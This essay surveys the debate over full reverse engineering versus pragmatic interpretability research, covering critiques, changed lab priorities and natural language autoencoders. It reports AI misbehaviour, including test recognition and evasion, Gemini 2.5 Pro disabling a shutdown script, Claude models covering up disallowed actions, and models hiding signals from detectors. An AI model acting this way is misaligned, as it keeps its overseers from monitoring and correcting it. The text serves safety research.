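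How much of a model researchers need to understand depends on their purpose. Understanding one circuit may be enough to explain a known problem, but ruling out unknown problems requires knowing that nothing important lies elsewhere in the model. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the research of the time as a foundation for larger aims, with superposition as the immediate problem and scaling to large models still ahead. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved towards nearer-term problems, while some researchers at OpenAI and Goodfire still defend the original goal of full reverse engineering.

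### Complexity and track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the goal of full reverse engineering is a mistake. They were responding partly to Amodei, who hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

Their main argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind has to leave things out. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If an explanation that short were accurate, the model could probably have been far smaller in the first place. A short explanation will tend to omit the rare cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the cases in which a system does something dangerous.

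This is a good argument against expecting a short summary, but reverse engineering doesn't require one. Engineers can't keep an operating system's source code in their heads, so they look up the parts they need. A complete description of a model could be very long and still be useful if people or software could search it. Length is still a problem, though. Even for a one-layer model, the pruned list of virtual weights had about 50 million entries.

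Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record, and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". Their examples include saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, and a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning vanished when researchers tried a different dataset. They also cite a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, in which researchers worked for months to find components that seemed responsible for a task, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

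The record looks worse because the list combines several research programmes. Olah promoted circuits as an alternative to saliency maps, so the failure of saliency maps is hardly evidence against circuits. The Chinchilla study is more relevant, and later circuit searches have also had trouble with small changes to a task.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the claim that this research has produced no returns. One of its examples is that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which process text by updating a fixed-size summary instead of attending to every earlier token. This is a practical result of circuits research, but it improved the models' capabilities rather than their safety.

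Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they predict weather without tracing every molecule. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that track a property such as honesty, and then strengthen or suppress them. This can change a model's behaviour even if no one knows how the model computes those patterns.

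### Google DeepMind turns to measurable problems

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had worked on reverse engineering itself, so its change of direction carried more weight. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues said they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including their own. They saw no sign that autoencoder errors would go away, and models often compensated when researchers removed a component. Models designed to be readable seemed unlikely to become cheap enough to compete with leading ones. Most existing methods also worked poorly on what now mattered most, large models acting as agents and writing long chains of reasoning.

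They also thought they had been wrong in 2024 to judge autoencoders mainly by how accurately a given number of active features reconstructed a model's activations. Perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody could say what researchers could do with a somewhat smaller error. They learned more from "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for a problem expected in future models. One was the comparison of classifiers on unfamiliar data, in which they had expected autoencoder features to do better.

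Their main example of the new approach is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. The researchers used a steering vector, which is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts. If the activations are (3, 1) on a prompt about being tested and (1, 1) on a prompt about ordinary use, the vector is (2, 0), and subtracting it should make the model act less as if it were being tested. When they subtracted a vector like this, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

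The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The experiment did not require knowing how the model recognizes a test. But Nanda and colleagues point out that a central difficulty with such experiments is ruling out side effects of the intervention, so the 8% does not directly measure how the model would behave outside a test.

Another case didn't require looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

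Nanda and colleagues call reverse engineering one bet among several and want researchers to judge it by what it achieves on tasks. They don't say that it should stop. Wiblin, a podcast host, describes Nanda's own view more bluntly, as a warning that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

One commenter on the *Alignment Forum* version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that scientists can rarely predict what a breakthrough will be good for, just as Newton could not have planned the uses of mechanics before he had the theory. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The disagreement is partly about when highly advanced AI will arrive. Nanda and colleagues want results within about ten years, and especially value work that could be useful in two to five, because they think it may arrive that soon. Someone who expects it much later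 has more reason to fund slow basic research.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic had been the main centre of circuits research on language models since 2021. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved substantially away from its long-term agenda of decomposing models into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had focused more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that isn't apparent from a model's words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize.

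Lindsey starts from the growing need for interpretability, while Nanda and colleagues emphasize disappointing results more. Claude models had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

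This weakens one lesson of the shutdown case. Reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning worked because the conflict that confused the model appeared there. A more capable model might resolve such a conflict without writing it out, and investigators would then have to look at its activations, though they might not need to find a circuit.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic now has a tool for interpreting activations that doesn't use circuits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the vector. The reconstructions captured 60–80%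 of the variance in the activations. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, anyone can read these descriptions, whereas trained researchers had to interpret the outputs of earlier tools such as attribution graphs.

The team used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version had sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. But the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to persistently treat the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

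The audit also found signs that the model recognized tests without saying so. When a scenario gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, it declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a possible test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can directly check that description against what the model believed. However, such descriptions mentioned testing more often in tests than in real use, and less often when researchers made the tests more realistic.

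The tool's descriptions also often contained false claims about the text the model was reading, such as naming a historical source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only the claims about the text, so false claims about the model's thoughts may be more or less common. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular statement, so the tool may invent the thoughts that investigators want to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guard against this by confirming their main findings with other methods.

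### The case for continuing

In December 2025, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, responded to the change of mood in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compares simpler methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. In this comparison, full reverse engineering is like using a proper debugger, which shows the program's state directly and often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this would matter most when competing explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model secretly working against its developers acts just like one that isn't.

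The other main argument concerns future models. Developers can't tell when a method will stop working if they know only that it works. Understanding why it works gives them a better chance of noticing that a new model no longer meets the conditions the method depends on. This is close to the third part of the 2021 safety case.

Gao also rejects the idea that ambitious research lacks good measures of progress. Researchers can already test how well their explanations predict activations and how faithful their circuits are. By Gao's account, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so the field uses weaker ones and can make them stricter as it improves. The zero scores show how far researchers are from a full explanation.

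As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect object circuit with circuits from sparse models. The heads in the indirect object circuit have 1,664 channels, or dimensions, in total, while the sparse models' circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison isn't equal, because the sparse models were built to be readable and GPT-2 small was not. The longer-term plan is to build a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and to use what is learned from it to build the next.

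A commenter on the essay argued that full understanding is unattainable even if people can look up details when they need them. To be certain of an answer about one part of a model, they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere changes it, which requires understanding the whole model. If researchers settle for better-supported answers instead of certainty, the goal starts to resemble pragmatic interpretability. This is a serious objection to the word "fully", but the commenter still wanted ambitious research to continue because it may produce methods that work on very different future models.

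Another commenter pointed out that the simpler tools have a limit, because a model trained not to set off a detector may learn to hide the signal and keep the behaviour. A mechanistic account might help developers fix the cause instead, and might be harder to evade. No one has yet convincingly tested either advantage on a leading model.

Goodfire is more optimistic. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that AI does not have to be a black box and that the main uncertainty is whether the tools will arrive before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. Cammarata wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly, using AI agents to run experiments at scale, and describes feeling able for the first time to mostly understand a non-trivial network, the retrained InceptionV1. If agents can do most of the work, the months that people spent on curve detectors are a poor guide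 to how much effort future research will take. But agents would also have to check one another's explanations, and an image classifier is much simpler than a leading language model.

The optimistic view has attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

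### Circuits and simpler tools on the same problems

Attribution graphs and descriptions of activations can be compared directly in a few cases. The graphs first showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same behaviour in Opus 4.6 by reading descriptions of its activations at the end of the first line. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time. The descriptions made the plan much easier to see, but they didn't show which earlier features produced it or how it affected the next line.

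Both methods also contributed to one finding in the Opus 4.6 audit. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The activation descriptions, which take little effort to produce, suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. They mentioned deception only at the token where it gave its answer. An attribution graph then confirmed the early calculation and showed that the model attended to both results, but more strongly to its own.

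In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods.

Neurons were more distinctively useful in a study of "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Models trained this way did worse on questions about cybersecurity, as intended. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and studying the neurons helped them see how. A developer who looked only at the test scores would have thought the knowledge was gone. The 2021 safety case rested on the hope of finding unnoticed problems like this, and Shone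 and Dunlap found this one without a full account of the model.

A fairer contest could use models that researchers have trained to have a hidden goal, which investigators then try to discover. In a related test, AI agents with natural language autoencoders found the cause of a model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, even without access to its training data. Teams using circuits could take the same test on models whose outputs reveal little, where a mechanistic account should help most if Gao's argument is right.
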